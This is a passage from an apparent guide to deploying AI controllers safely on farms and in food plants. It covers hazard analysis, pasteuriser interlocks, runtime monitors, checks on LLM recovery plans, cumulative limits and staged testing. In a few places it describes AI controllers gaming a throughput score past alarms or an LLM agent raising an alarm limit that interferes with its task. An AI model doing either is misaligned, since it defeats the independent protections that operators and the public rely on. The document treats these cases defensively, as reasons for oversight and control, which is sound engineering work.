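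Checks can also be too sensitive. If a farm has 40 sensors and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any day, the daily chance of at least one false alarm is 33 per cent. A controller that went into its fallback every time would spend a third of the season in fallback, and somebody would soon switch the checks off. An unknown reading should therefore change only how the controller treats the block that the sensor covers.

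## Building protection that does not depend on the AI

A safety trip that works without the controller is one kind of independent protection layer, a device or procedure that prevents a hazard even if the controller and its sensors fail. In a pasteuriser, for example, a valve sends underheated milk back to the start, whatever the temperature controller is doing. Many other processes on farms and in food plants have no such device, so the owner first has to find out which hazards are unprotected.

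### Finding the hazards

Most food manufacturers use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A team lists what could make the food unsafe at each production step and identifies the steps where control is essential, called critical control points. For each one, the team sets a limit, a way to monitor it and an action to take if the process breaks it, and arranges checks and records. In a dairy, pasteurisation is a critical control point. The milk must stay at a set temperature for a set time, and the dairy diverts any milk that doesn't.

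A HACCP plan identifies the critical step but gives less detail on how a controller that keeps changing the flow and temperature could get that step wrong. Chemical plants use a more detailed method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team works through the drawings pipe by pipe and combines each quantity, such as flow or pressure, with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". "More flow" in a pasteuriser means the milk spends too little time at the right temperature. The team then writes down the causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

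HAZOP covers pipes and pumps thoroughly, but analysts can easily enter "controller fault" as a cause and move on. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the decisions. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback each controller gets, then ask when each control action would be unsafe. This suits an AI controller, which can issue a harmful command even when no part is broken.

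Suppose an AI controller sets the flow and temperature of a pasteuriser, and its score is the value of the milk processed minus the cost of energy. STPA looks for four kinds of unsafe action:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Why the AI might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | The plant switches to sweetened milk, which needs 3 °C more, but the setpoint stays the same | Nobody connected the recipe change to the AI |
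| Given but harmful | The pump speeds up, and the milk spends less than 15 seconds in the holding tube | The score rewards litres per hour |
| Given at the wrong time | After a stop, the flow rises before the heater has caught up | The simulator used in training had a faster heater |
| Stopped too soon | The hot cleaning wash ends early | Cleaning uses energy and produces no milk |

Each row leads to a requirement. For the restart, the AI must not raise the flow until the milk leaving the holding tube has been hot enough for, say, a minute. None of the three methods estimates how likely an error is, and the team can use them to find only the errors it can imagine, so it should include operators who have seen the plant go wrong.

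### How a pasteuriser protects itself

The model regulation for American dairies is the FDA's *Grade "A" Pasteurized Milk Ordinance* (2023), which the states adopt and enforce. In 1938, milk accounted for 25 per cent of US disease outbreaks from contaminated food and water. According to the FDA, the share is now below 1 per cent, though pasteurisation is only one of the reasons.

The Oregon Department of Agriculture's *High Temperature Short Time (HTST) Pasteurizer Operator Study Manual* (2022) explains how the protection works:

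1. A pump with a limited speed pushes the milk through a heater, which warms it to at least 72 °C.
2. The milk flows through a holding tube long enough for the journey to take at least 15 seconds.
3. At the end of the tube it passes two thermometers. Operators read one of them, and the other belongs to a recorder that controls the diversion valve.
4. If the milk is hot enough, the recorder lets the valve send it forward. Otherwise the valve returns it to the supply tank.

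The valve needs both electricity and compressed air to send milk forward. If either fails, a spring pushes it into the diverting position, and it must get there in less than a second. In plants that time the milk with a flow meter, the valve also diverts when the flow is too high.

Every day, operators compare the two thermometers and check the temperatures at which the valve opens and closes. The recording thermometer may never read higher than the other one. Inspectors put seals on the recorder, its sensor, the pump drive, the flow alarms, the valve timers and the inputs to any computerised controls. They test the equipment at installation, at least every three months, and after any change that might affect it. A plant that breaks a seal must tell the state within 24 hours.

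An AI controller can work within this arrangement without weakening it. It can choose any temperature above the legal minimum and any pump speed below the sealed maximum, and it can read the recorder but not write to it. If it speeds up the pump too soon after a stop, the plant loses time reheating milk, but nobody falls ill.

The valve does not cover everything in the table. With sweetened milk, it protects people only if its threshold has been raised by 3 °C, so the recipe switch should change the heating temperature and the valve's threshold together. The valve does not protect against a shortened wash, because a thermometer cannot detect that hot milk has passed through dirty pipes. Cleaning needs a separate timer that the AI cannot control, and a person to inspect the result.

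Pump speeds also affect the pressure in the heat exchanger, where outgoing pasteurised milk warms incoming raw milk through a single thickness of metal to save energy. The pressure on the pasteurised side has to stay at least 1 psi (about 0.07 bar) higher than on the raw side, so that any leak flows into the raw milk. Separate pressure controls enforce this, and an AI that adjusts the pumps must not be able to override them.

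The same principles work on farms. In a livestock house, a thermostat with its own sensor can run the fans at full speed above a fixed temperature, and an electromagnet can hold the side vents shut so that they fall open when the power fails. A mechanical valve can close an irrigation line after a set volume of water. The simplest way to prevent a fertiliser overdose is to use a pump that is too small to deliver that much.

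### One degree too cool

The lethality of a heat treatment depends on both time and temperature. Microbiologists describe the effect of temperature with the z-value, the number of degrees that makes killing ten times as fast. Compared with 15 seconds at 72 °C, a treatment of t seconds at temperature T has a relative lethality of

L = (t / 15) × 10^((T − 72) / z)

The z-value, the temperature rise that allows a tenfold cut in heating time, differs between organisms, but the legal limits can be used to estimate it. The Oregon Department of Agriculture's table allows either 1 second at 191 °F or 0.01 seconds at 212 °F. A rise of 21 °F, or 11.7 °C, therefore offsets a hundredfold cut in time, so z is about 5.8 °C. At that value, milk that is 1 °C too cool receives 10^(−1/5.8), or 67 per cent, of the intended lethality.

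This figure comes from regulation rather than from measurements on a particular bacterium. Between 161 and 191 °F, the same table implies a z of about 14 °C, which would make the loss 15 per cent instead of 33.

Losing a third of the lethality increases the number of surviving bacteria by much more than a third, because each stretch of heating kills a fraction of whatever is still alive. Suppose the full treatment makes six tenfold reductions, leaving one bacterium in a million alive. At 67 per cent of the lethality, the treatment makes only about four tenfold reductions, and one bacterium in 11,000 survives, roughly 90 times as many.

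An optimiser using this formula could raise the dairy's output by a tenth with very little extra heating. With a z of 5.8 °C, heating the milk by another 0.24 °C makes up for pumping it 10 per cent faster. But if the true z were 14 °C, the milk would need another 0.6 °C, so 0.24 °C would leave it underheated. The rule for ordinary milk avoids this by requiring at least 72 °C for at least 15 seconds, and slightly exceeding one minimum does not make up for missing the other. Safety limits for an AI controller should also be fixed bounds that it cannot trade against each other.

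### Hidden failures

Industrial plants with serious hazards use several layers of protection, such as an alarm that calls a person, an automatic trip that shuts the process down, and a wall that contains a spill. A layer counts as independent only if it can prevent the harm on its own and doesn't share a sensor, power supply or software with the others.

A trip may sit idle for years, so it can break without anyone noticing. Suppose such failures occur at a rate of λ a year and technicians test the trip every T years. The chance that it has failed grows from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. The average is the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

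PFD = λT / 2

With 0.02 hidden failures a year and yearly tests, the PFD is 0.01. The accident rate is the PFD times the demand rate, which is how often the process needs the trip. At 0.1 demands a year, that gives 0.001 accidents a year, or one in a thousand years.

Now suppose an AI optimiser saves energy by running closer to the limit, and demands on the trip rise to one a year. The trip is as reliable as before, but the accident rate is ten times as high, at one in a hundred years. A small change of setpoint is enough to do this. If a temperature varies around its setpoint in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, a setpoint 1.2 °C above the limit leaves it too cold 0.003 per cent of the time. A setpoint 0.9 °C above the limit leaves it too cold 0.13 per cent of the time, about 40 times as much.

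The owner can compensate by testing more often. Testing every three months instead of every year cuts the PFD in this example to 0.0025. Counting the demands on the protection also helps. If the safety case assumed one trip in ten years and the AI has caused two since spring, the assumption is wrong, and the setpoint should go back to its old value until someone knows why the trips happened. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners calls for thresholds that return a process to conventional control, and a limit on the number of trips would be a good one.

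The formula assumes that demands are rarer than tests. If demands come every week, almost every hidden failure is followed by a demand before a technician finds it, and the accident rate approaches λ, which here is one in 50 years.

Adding a second layer of protection helps less than multiplying the two failure rates would imply. If two trips each fail once in 100 demands, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of their failures have a common cause, such as a shared power supply or the same careless technician, they will fail together about once in 1,000.

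### Protection that had already failed

The formula also assumes that a test finds every failure and leaves the device in working order. At the Buncefield oil depot, north-west of London, testing disabled the trip. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, published jointly by the British safety and environmental regulators in 2011, describes what happened.

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol from a pipeline was filling Tank 912. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, so the screen showed a constant level while the tank went on filling. The tank's three high-level alarms all took their readings from that gauge, so none of them sounded. An independent switch near the top should then have closed the valves, but it didn't work. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded just after 6:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire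 burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

The switch had a test lever that, when raised, set off the alarm as a full tank would. The manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and technicians tested it in that role by lowering the lever. On a high-level switch, the lowered position served no purpose and disabled the device. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the installers thought it was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay down or fall after a test, so a switch that had just passed might no longer work. The manufacturer has since added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

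The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, but they didn't always log the fault, so the operations manager didn't know how often it happened. DNV GL (2016), a certification company, later analysed the accident with a system-theoretic method related to STPA. Its diagrams include the valve, the switch and the defect log through which the manager should have learned about the faults.

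Several of the weaknesses at Buncefield would matter more with an AI in charge. Supervisors used the alarms as a filling guide, and when space was short they let the level pass the highest of the three alarms. An optimiser rewarded for throughput would learn to do the same. The gauging system also let everyone in the control room change the alarm settings. The Competent Authority found no sign that this contributed to the accident, but an LLM agent logged in to such a system could raise an alarm limit that interfered with its task. The screen also had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected.

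Outside auditors had inspected the depot but checked only that procedures existed, not that they worked. A test that would have found the fault starts with a real or simulated high level at the sensor, checks that the resulting signal closes the valve, and ends with a second person confirming that everything is back in its working position.

Food plants have had similar failures. In 2007, canned chilli sauce from the American company Castleberry's caused an outbreak of botulism. Canneries sterilise sealed cans in large pressure cookers called retorts, and faulty retorts had allowed spores to survive. These can grow and produce toxin in a sealed can after it leaves the factory. If a controller adjusted the retorts to save steam, its data would show lower costs and normal output even if the cans were dangerous.

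### Switching to a simpler controller

A trip that stops the process is no use where stopping is itself dangerous, as with the fans in a livestock house. Runtime assurance keeps the process running under a different controller. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers understand well. In a pig house, it might work like this:

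1. The AI proposes a command, such as slowing the fans to save electricity.
2. A separate monitor reads its own thermometer and calculates how hot the house could get, in the worst case, before the backup could take effect.
3. If the house would stay below the limit even then, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If not, the monitor cuts off the AI and hands the fans to a plain thermostat.
5. The AI gets the fans back after the temperature has been safe for a set time, or after a person has looked into the cause.

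The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to succeed. If the limit is T_max, the house warms by at most r degrees a minute, the monitor checks every c minutes and the fans need b minutes to take effect, the switching point is

T_switch = T_max − r × (c + b)

If the limit is 32 °C, the house warms by 0.5 °C a minute, the monitor checks every minute and the fans need three minutes to take effect, the monitor must step in at 30 °C. Grown pigs give off far more heat than young ones, so a warming rate measured in the first week would be too low by the time the pigs are grown. If the house later warmed by 1 °C a minute, the monitor would have to step in at 28 °C.

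This design is appealing because engineers don't have to prove anything about the AI, whether it is an RL policy or an LLM agent. They have to show only that the monitor is right and that the thermostat can rescue the house from any state the monitor permits. They can do that for a thermostat and a page of code.

Having a monitor hand control from the AI to a thermostat has practical drawbacks. When it is 31 °C outside, the thermostat will be in charge for hours and the AI will contribute nothing. If the monitor uses the same thermometer as the AI, both fail when it does. For LLMs, Du and Chan favour a related design that passes every output through a safety filter before it takes effect. They also found that formal safety assurances often weaken as the models in control systems become more capable, and they call the lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem.

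### Checking an LLM's plan before it runs

A monitor of this kind judges one command at a time. When a pump fails or a pipe clogs, the plant may need a sequence of commands or new targets, and several research groups have proposed using LLMs to work these out. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed recent design, in which the LLM can propose a recovery but cannot carry it out. Ordinary software detects the fault. The LLM then receives the relevant part of a database describing the plant and proposes a plan. A simulator runs the plan, and fixed rules check the outcome against interlocks (hard-wired or programmed conditions that block unsafe combinations), operating limits and the time allowed. If the plan fails these checks, the LLM receives the reason and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, a conventional safety system takes over.

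Vyas and colleagues tested this on two simulated plants with two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The first plant mixes liquids from three tanks in a fourth. To recover from a fault, the model must choose which valves and pumps to switch on. The second is a chemical reactor that gives off heat, where the model must choose new targets for temperature, level and inflow. The researchers ran each model on each fault ten times.

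| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer: pump failure, clogging or leak | 10 of 10 each | 10 of 10 each |
| Mixer: worn pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixer: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: weaker pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: deposits reduce cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve almost shut | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

These results add up to 50 mixer runs per model, but the paper gives totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60. The reactor totals are 28 and 23 out of 30.

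GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed, but it added ones that weren't needed. With the worn pump, it kept switching on the main pump as well, and 71 of its 184 activations were wrong. With the faulty sensor, it sent the liquid through a bypass although the normal route still worked. Telling it what was wrong often didn't help. With the cooling valve almost shut, for example, no run that needed a second attempt succeeded.

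Vyas and colleagues counted a reactor run as failed whenever the conventional fallback had to take over, even if the plant kept operating. The success rates therefore measure how useful the LLM is, while safety depends on the checks and the fallback. When deposits reduced the reactor's cooling, a good plan was to cut the inflow and accept less production, the kind of compromise an operator would otherwise have to make.

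The checks have weaknesses too. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares two types. A symbolic check tests whether the equipment exists and whether the plant may move from its present state to the proposed one. It takes almost no time, but it would accept a temperature that the cooling system can't reach. A simulation would catch that error but takes longer. It can also test a plan only against faults that somebody has modelled, and its results are only as good as the model's match to the plant. In the reactor software that accompanies the tutorial, plans are checked against the same model that simulates the plant, so the two always agree. A real dryer with a worn fan would not match its model so well.

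The tutorial concludes that the checks, the plant database and the link to existing safety systems matter more in practice than the choice of model family, but it gives no performance figures. In the reactor, two models from the same company scored 10 and 4 out of 10 with identical checks. The tutorial's conclusion is more convincing for safety than for usefulness, because a system with good checks and a weak model mostly runs on its fallback.

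*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, describes a general design that hands control to a fallback or a person when the AI runs out of attempts to produce a command that passes the safety check. In the heater test, however, the software then applied the best command it had, even if that command had not passed. This did no harm on a heater limited to 0.3 watts. On a boiler, the check would only delay an unsafe command, not block it.

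The model was also slow to decide, taking 34 seconds on average and up to 73 on the physical rig. The heaters kept warming in the meantime, so the model was often correcting a situation that had already changed. A conventional controller tracked the target more closely, with an average error of 0.76 degrees against 1.03 for GPT-3.5. One model's forecast of a heater's temperature was 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds, so forecasts should come from a simulator rather than the LLM.

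These models are old, and newer ones would probably pass the checks more often. The checks should still stay in place, and the agent should not be able to change them, because even a capable model can be wrong about the plant. In practice, only the checking program, not the agent's account, should have permission to write to the valves.

### Harm made of permitted actions

All these checks cover only the next few minutes. A plan to apply 8 millimetres of water to a field where that much is allowed passes them all, and it passes again the next day. The seasonal limit of 500 millimetres suggested earlier would stop a controller that does this every day, but not until day 63.

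A running allowance catches it much sooner. Suppose the field's water account can hold at most 24 millimetres. Each morning the software adds 4 millimetres, up to that limit, and then subtracts whatever the controller applies. A controller that always uses the daily maximum of 8 empties a full account in five days and can apply only 4 on the sixth. Over 120 days it can never apply more than 24 + 119 × 4, or 500 millimetres, so the account enforces the seasonal limit as well. In a hot spell, a full account still allows 7 millimetres a day for six days.

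The allowance should follow the crop's needs, with less in spring and more in midsummer. Leaching water has a separate allowance. Too little water can also cause harm, so the account needs a lower bound. If a lettuce bed has had no water for two days, or an orchard has had no leaching by the end of winter, someone should get a message.

The same method works for other quantities that add up:

- kilograms of nitrogen per hectare over a season
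- hours that a heat exchanger has run since its last cleaning
- degrees by which a setpoint has moved from the value a person chose
- times that a protective trip has had to act in a month

The running total of water used should be kept in a separate controller with its own water meter. If it is kept in the agent's notes, an error in summarizing those notes can reset it. The total also has to survive restarts, software updates and changes of model, because otherwise a crash would restore the full allowance.

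Cumulative limits protect only against harm that someone has thought to measure. They would not have revealed the drop in top-grade chrysanthemums at Bleiswijk, for example. A water allowance also does not show whether the water went to the right place.

### The same model on many farms

The protections described so far each cover a single site, but if a thousand farms use the same AI controller, one flaw can affect them all. Suppose each farm has a 1 per cent chance of a ruined season in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten farms lose a crop each year, and insurance can cover them. If the only cause is a flaw that all the farms share, the average is still ten a year, but all thousand lose their crops in the same year, about once a century. An insurer may not survive that year, and buyers can't make up the shortage from neighbouring farms.

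Tzachor and colleagues (2022) gave an early warning of this kind in *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities*. The systemic risks they described included models that optimize for yield at the expense of the surrounding ecology, and the safety and security problems of running one machine-learning platform on a very large scale. They recommended testing such systems in digital sandboxes before wider use. The paper is about what could happen, and public evidence of a shared model failing across many farms is still lacking.

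A smaller shared error might be harder to deal with than a ruined season, because farmers often judge a crop by comparing it with their neighbours'. If one model cuts the yield of every farm in a valley by 4 per cent, all the harvests are equally disappointing and everyone blames the weather. Identical controllers can also cause trouble when each is working properly. If they all read the same forecast and start irrigating at the same hour, the pressure in the shared canal or pipeline drops, and the farms at the far end get too little water.

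Local protection limits the damage only if it works differently from the AI system it guards against. A bad software update could disable software limits from the same supplier at a thousand sites, especially if the update that changes the model can also change the limits. Thermostats with their own sensors will not fail for that reason. Backup schedules can also fail together if the supplier gives every customer the same default.

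Suppliers can reduce the risk by updating a few farms first. An irrigation model whose mistakes show at harvest needs a full season on those farms before the others get it, whereas a trial of a few days may be enough for a web service. Security fixes can't wait that long, because an attacker who knows of a vulnerability can exploit it on every farm at once. The supplier must therefore be able to repair the software without replacing the model, and a buyer can ask for this in the contract.

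## Testing before the controller takes over

Testing a controller on a few farms for a season is the most expensive way to find its faults, so cheaper tests should come first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long introduction to the field, recommends a sequence that a farm or food plant could follow in five stages. Engineers first test the new policy in a simulator, then on replays of past data, then beside the old controller, and then in a limited live trial. They deploy it fully only after testing the monitoring and the way to switch back to the old controller.

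| Stage | Who controls the process | What stops the move to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The AI, in software only | It does worse than the conventional controller in weather, soil or crops it will meet, or it breaks a limit |
| Replay of past records | Nobody, as the season is over | The simulator misses the recorded climate by more than an agreed margin, or the AI's proposals add up to a season nobody would accept |
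| Shadow running | People or the old controller, while the AI only proposes | Data go missing, staff quietly correct the AI's inputs, or nobody can explain why it disagrees with them |
| Limited live control | The AI, in one block and within narrow limits | It breaches a limit, the switch back fails, or the block does worse than its conventional neighbour |
| Full control | The AI, within its agreed authority | Nothing follows, but a new model, sensor or crop sends it back to shadow running |

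### Wheat in a different climate

Developers should use a simulator to test a controller under conditions it was not trained for, because mistakes there do no real damage. Such tests can greatly change the assessment of a controller. In a wheat simulation by Kaushik and colleagues, an RL policy failed almost completely after it was moved to another location. An LLM agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with no training for the task, grew the same crop for the same 241 days.

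| Environment and controller | Yield (kg/ha) | Irrigation (cm) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota, weather of 2000: RL policy | 5,976 | 141 | 554 |
| South Dakota, weather of 2000: LLM agent | 4,152 | 21 | 68 |
| Belgium, weather of 1984, other soil: RL policy | 110 | 113 | 632 |
| Belgium, weather of 1984, other soil: LLM agent | 6,519 | 28.5 | 98 |

The RL policy was trained in the South Dakota environment, where it harvested 44 per cent more than the LLM agent. A buyer who saw only that yield would have chosen the policy, but its water and nitrogen use was already a warning sign. It applied 93 kilograms of nitrogen per tonne of grain, compared with the agent's 16.

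The comparison covers only one pair of environments, and the paper gives a single yield for each controller in each, with no spread over repeated runs. The RL policy's narrow training lasted about a million steps, or 2 hours and 44 minutes on an ordinary computer. The Belgian environment also seems to suit wheat better, because the agent harvested 57 per cent more there, so weather and soil probably account for part of its 6,519 kilograms. Nobody has repeated the experiment in a real field. Still, the comparison shows that a test in the training environment can rank two controllers in the wrong order.

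### A year of greenhouse trials

In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng gave each system the harder job of finding good climate settings for an unfamiliar greenhouse when every trial crop took half a year. After one simulated year with four compartments, each system recommended one set of settings, and the researchers calculated the average margin for those settings in three other weather years.

| System | Margin over 48 sites (€/m²) |
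|---|---|
| Bayesian optimiser with prior knowledge | 33.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 29.6 |
| Standard grower setting, no trials | 29.3 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.0 |

After a year of trials, the three low-cost language models did about as well as the standard grower setting. The Bayesian optimiser, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial, did clearly better. Unlike the language models, however, it started from the grower setting and had learned from other simulated sites. A plain version without this knowledge had scored €7.30 below the grower setting in a pilot, so Bayesian optimisation alone does not explain the lead.

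The language models planted without regard to in-season readings and stopped a growing crop in only one campaign. An agent that doesn't act on its readings won't correct a slow failure. A developer can test for this by running the same season twice, once with healthy readings and once with readings that slowly get worse, and comparing what the agent does.

The ranking also depended on the rate of heat exchange through the side walls, which is uncertain. When Ding and Feng raised it to 4 watts per square metre per degree on 16 of the sites, from values between 1 and 3, the gap between the optimiser and DeepSeek's model shrank from €5.23 to €2.19, and MiMo's model matched the optimiser. If a plausible change in one assumption reverses the choice of controller, somebody should measure that quantity in the real greenhouse before the project continues.

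### Expert advice and unfamiliar simulators

The instructions an agent receives can matter as much as the model. *Full-Season Agent Evaluation in Soybean Farm Operations under Real-World Agricultural Process Dynamics*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares nine ways of building a farm agent. The agents' full-season yield was 34 per cent below the expert benchmark without advice from human experts, and 7 per cent below it with their advice. Advice from another LLM acting as the expert also improved the yield, but by less. The test environment combined a research farm's process models, sensors, machinery workflows and old operating records, so the harvests were probably simulated.

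An owner should test the agent with the exact instructions it will have in operation. If an agronomist at the supplier wrote five pages of advice for the demonstration, the results show how the agent performs with that advice, and a farm with different soil may need different advice.

In *AGRIMANAGER*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well training carries over to new conditions. They used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three crop simulators. In most tests, a score of 0 was equivalent to doing nothing and 1 to following a scripted schedule based on agronomic advice. The trained model coped well with some changes. After training on normal weather, it stayed ahead of a conventional RL policy in drought, wet, hot and cold years. Renaming the input fields hardly affected its score, which stayed between 4.4 and 5.4 across seven versions of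 the inputs.

In the eighth version, Gui and colleagues removed the four readings that show whether the crop needs water or nutrients. The score fell to 0.94 on average, lower than the same model scored without any training. An owner can run this test by removing one sensor at a time. Any sensor whose loss ruins the result needs a spare, and its failure should trigger the fallback.

The model's performance fell most when the simulator changed. When it was trained on one simulator and tested in another, it did worse than the untrained model in four of six pairings. In the other two, it did better only because the untrained model had failed to answer in the required format. A real farm differs from any simulator at least as much as two simulators differ from each other, and Gui and colleagues warn against using such policies to schedule planting or inputs without local advice and field tests.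 Running the controller in another group's simulator before the first field test is an easy way to find out whether it has learned about crops or only about its own simulator.

Published results for the strongest models on season-long farm work are hard to find. Ding and Feng note that stronger models may behave differently from the low-cost ones they tested, which included GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model but not OpenAI's most capable. Suppliers could test stronger models cheaply, because the *SlowLab* code is public and a campaign cost between 5 and 8 US cents per model. Even at a hundred times that price, a campaign would cost less than $10.

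### Breaking things on purpose

Ordinary weather rarely exposes a controller's weaknesses, so engineers also inject faults by deliberately corrupting a reading or cutting a connection, then watch what happens. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a paper on vehicles, lists eight sensor faults to inject: a wrong gain, an offset, a stuck value, a delay, noise, lost packets, drift and spikes. Farm sensors can have all of them. Most produce a visible effect within a day of simulated time, but drift takes a whole season to show.

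Some faults are too severe for any controller to handle, so a ruined crop does not by itself prove that the controller failed. *Alpha* (2026), a test system for simulated robots directed by an LLM, accounts for this by running the same faults on a scripted controller. The LLM and the script each get 75 runs with the same random numbers and starting positions. If both fail, the fault was probably too severe. The all-seeing controller in Saad Saoud's ventilation study served the same purpose. He also decided before the runs how large a difference would count as harm.

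For slow failure, five tests are worth running before any real crop depends on the controller:

| Test | How to run it | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | Raise a soil probe's reading by 0.001 m³/m³ a week for 20 weeks, always in the same direction | The crop runs short of water and no check gives a warning |
| Changed cultivar | Shift the crop's preferred temperature by 1.5 °C and its growth rate by 15 per cent without telling the controller | The margin falls below that of the conventional controller |
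| Several years in a row | Simulate ten seasons that include three dry winters, and carry salt, groundwater and nitrate over from each to the next | Any of these is still getting worse at the end, even if yields are good |
| Model swap | Replace the model on day 90, once with the old history and once without | The setpoints move although the crop and weather have not changed |
| Communications outage | Cut the link for six hours, then for three days, and deliver the delayed readings all at once | The local fallback does not start, or the controller waters twice to catch up |

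The cultivar figures are the largest shifts that Ding and Feng allowed between their simulated sites. They assumed these ranges, so a breeder's data for the actual crop would be better.

Developers are most likely to skip the multi-year test, because a simulator that resets the soil every season cannot show salt building up. Gui and colleagues included a 19-year rotation of maize and soybeans in which the soil carried over between crops. However, the objective was gross revenue, so a policy could have degraded the soil and still scored well as long as harvests held up. The test needs to track each stock, such as salt in the soil, separately from the score.

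LLM agents make fault injection harder. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), fault injection is an old engineering method, but how to adapt it to agents is an open question because they fail through erratic reasoning rather than broken parts. Engineers need, at least, to repeat each test many times. If an agent makes a mistake one time in ten, they need 29 runs to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it. Ruling out a one-in-ten failure rate per season with the same confidence likewise takes 29 seasons without a failure.

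### Replaying past seasons

Engineers can test the simulator itself by feeding it the commands and weather of a past season and comparing the climate it predicts with the climate the sensors recorded. Ding and Feng did this before their main study, using records from the 2019 Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition in which teams grew real crops by remote control. Their simulator exceeded the error limits they had set in advance for temperature (2.58 °C against a limit of 2.04 °C) and humidity (9.98 percentage points against a limit of 8.50), and passed only for CO2. They state that their figures are not predictions for a real greenhouse, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but a supplier with the same result should not move on to a real crop.

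The usual remedy is to adjust the simulator until it matches the site. Bie, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, tuned the same simulator to the competition's records. They accepted a new set of parameters if it lowered a combined error and raised the temperature error by no more than 1 °C. On average, the temperature error fell by 0.18 °C, the humidity error by 4.3 percentage points and the CO2 error by 563 parts per million.

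These averages hide a trade. In one team's greenhouse, the CO2 error fell by 1,759 parts per million while the temperature error rose by 0.83 °C, and the parameters still passed. The combined error is

J = (temperature error) / 5 °C + (humidity error) / 20 points + (CO2 error) / 500 ppm

so an improvement of 100 parts per million in CO2 makes up for a whole degree of temperature. An owner who wants to hand over the night temperature should set a separate limit for that error. The comparison periods were also short. Bie and colleagues used windows of three days, the first half to choose the parameters and the second half to check them. A day and a half can reveal a badly modelled vent, but not a model whose crop slowly falls behind the real one. They describe the method as a check before greenhouse trials, not as evidence of higher yields.

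Engineers can also replay old readings to the controller and log what it would have done. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) calls this "advisor mode". At each step, the controller receives the recorded state of a past production batch and recommends an action. It then receives the next recorded state, regardless of what it recommended. The test therefore shows what the controller would do in realistic conditions, but not what would happen as a result.

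In a replay of a 120-day season, a controller might propose 1 millimetre less water each day than the grower gave. Each proposal looks harmless, but together they come to 120 millimetres. This total is not a forecast, because the controller's daily readings come from soil that the grower has watered properly. If it had been running the irrigation, it would have detected the soil drying out and might have corrected itself. The total is still a good reason to run the same season in the simulator, where the soil responds to the controller's decisions, before moving on. Whoever reviews a replay should always add up the daily differences as well as checking each one.

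A replay must also use the software that will run on the farm. In *SlowLab*, a tool that predicted a crop's final margin was trained with its inputs in one order but received them in another when it was used. It passed validation because the researchers tested it separately, with the inputs in the right order. On development data, the mix-up roughly doubled the tool's error at day 90, from €5.80 to €12.60 per square metre. The same mistake affected the optimiser, whose score rose from 31.1 to 33.6 after Ding and Feng found the problem and reran the campaigns. They published both sets of results. On a farm, a controller could similarly mistake the humidity for another value in its list of inputs and keep running on numbers that look plausible.

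### Shadow running

In shadow running, the controller receives live readings and proposes actions while people or the old controller remain in control. Its proposals can go only to a log or also be shown to staff. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) recommends showing them and recording which ones operators accept and reject, because this reveals whether operators understand the advice and whether it fits the way they work. But staff may start to follow the proposals, and then nobody knows what they would have done alone. If the owner only logs the proposals at first and shows them later, the owner gets a record of what staff do alone and of how they respond to the advice.

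Testing with live data reveals problems that tidy old records hide. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for smaller companies, lists missing data, fragile connections between programs, false alarms, and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. If a grower fixes a wrong date every Monday or types in the drainage figure by hand, the trial is partly testing the grower, and the controller may fail the first time the grower is on holiday.

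How long this stage should last depends on the process. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes a system for water plants that keeps changing a plant's configuration to confuse intruders, and tests each change on a simulation first. At a new plant, the system would only observe for 14 days, and could move on once the simulation's error had stayed below a fixed limit for seven days in a row. Two weeks may be enough for pumps and tanks that respond within hours. A tomato controller has to shadow at least one whole crop, because each crop sets its first fruit once and goes through one summer.

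The share of proposals that match the grower's decisions is a poor measure of success. Decisions can differ without doing harm, as in Saad Saoud's simulation, and a controller that always matches the grower offers no benefit. Reviewers learn more from disagreements that always go in the same direction. If the AI proposes slightly cooler nights every week, it has either found a saving or is wrong about the crop, and it should not get control until someone has established which.

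### Limited live control

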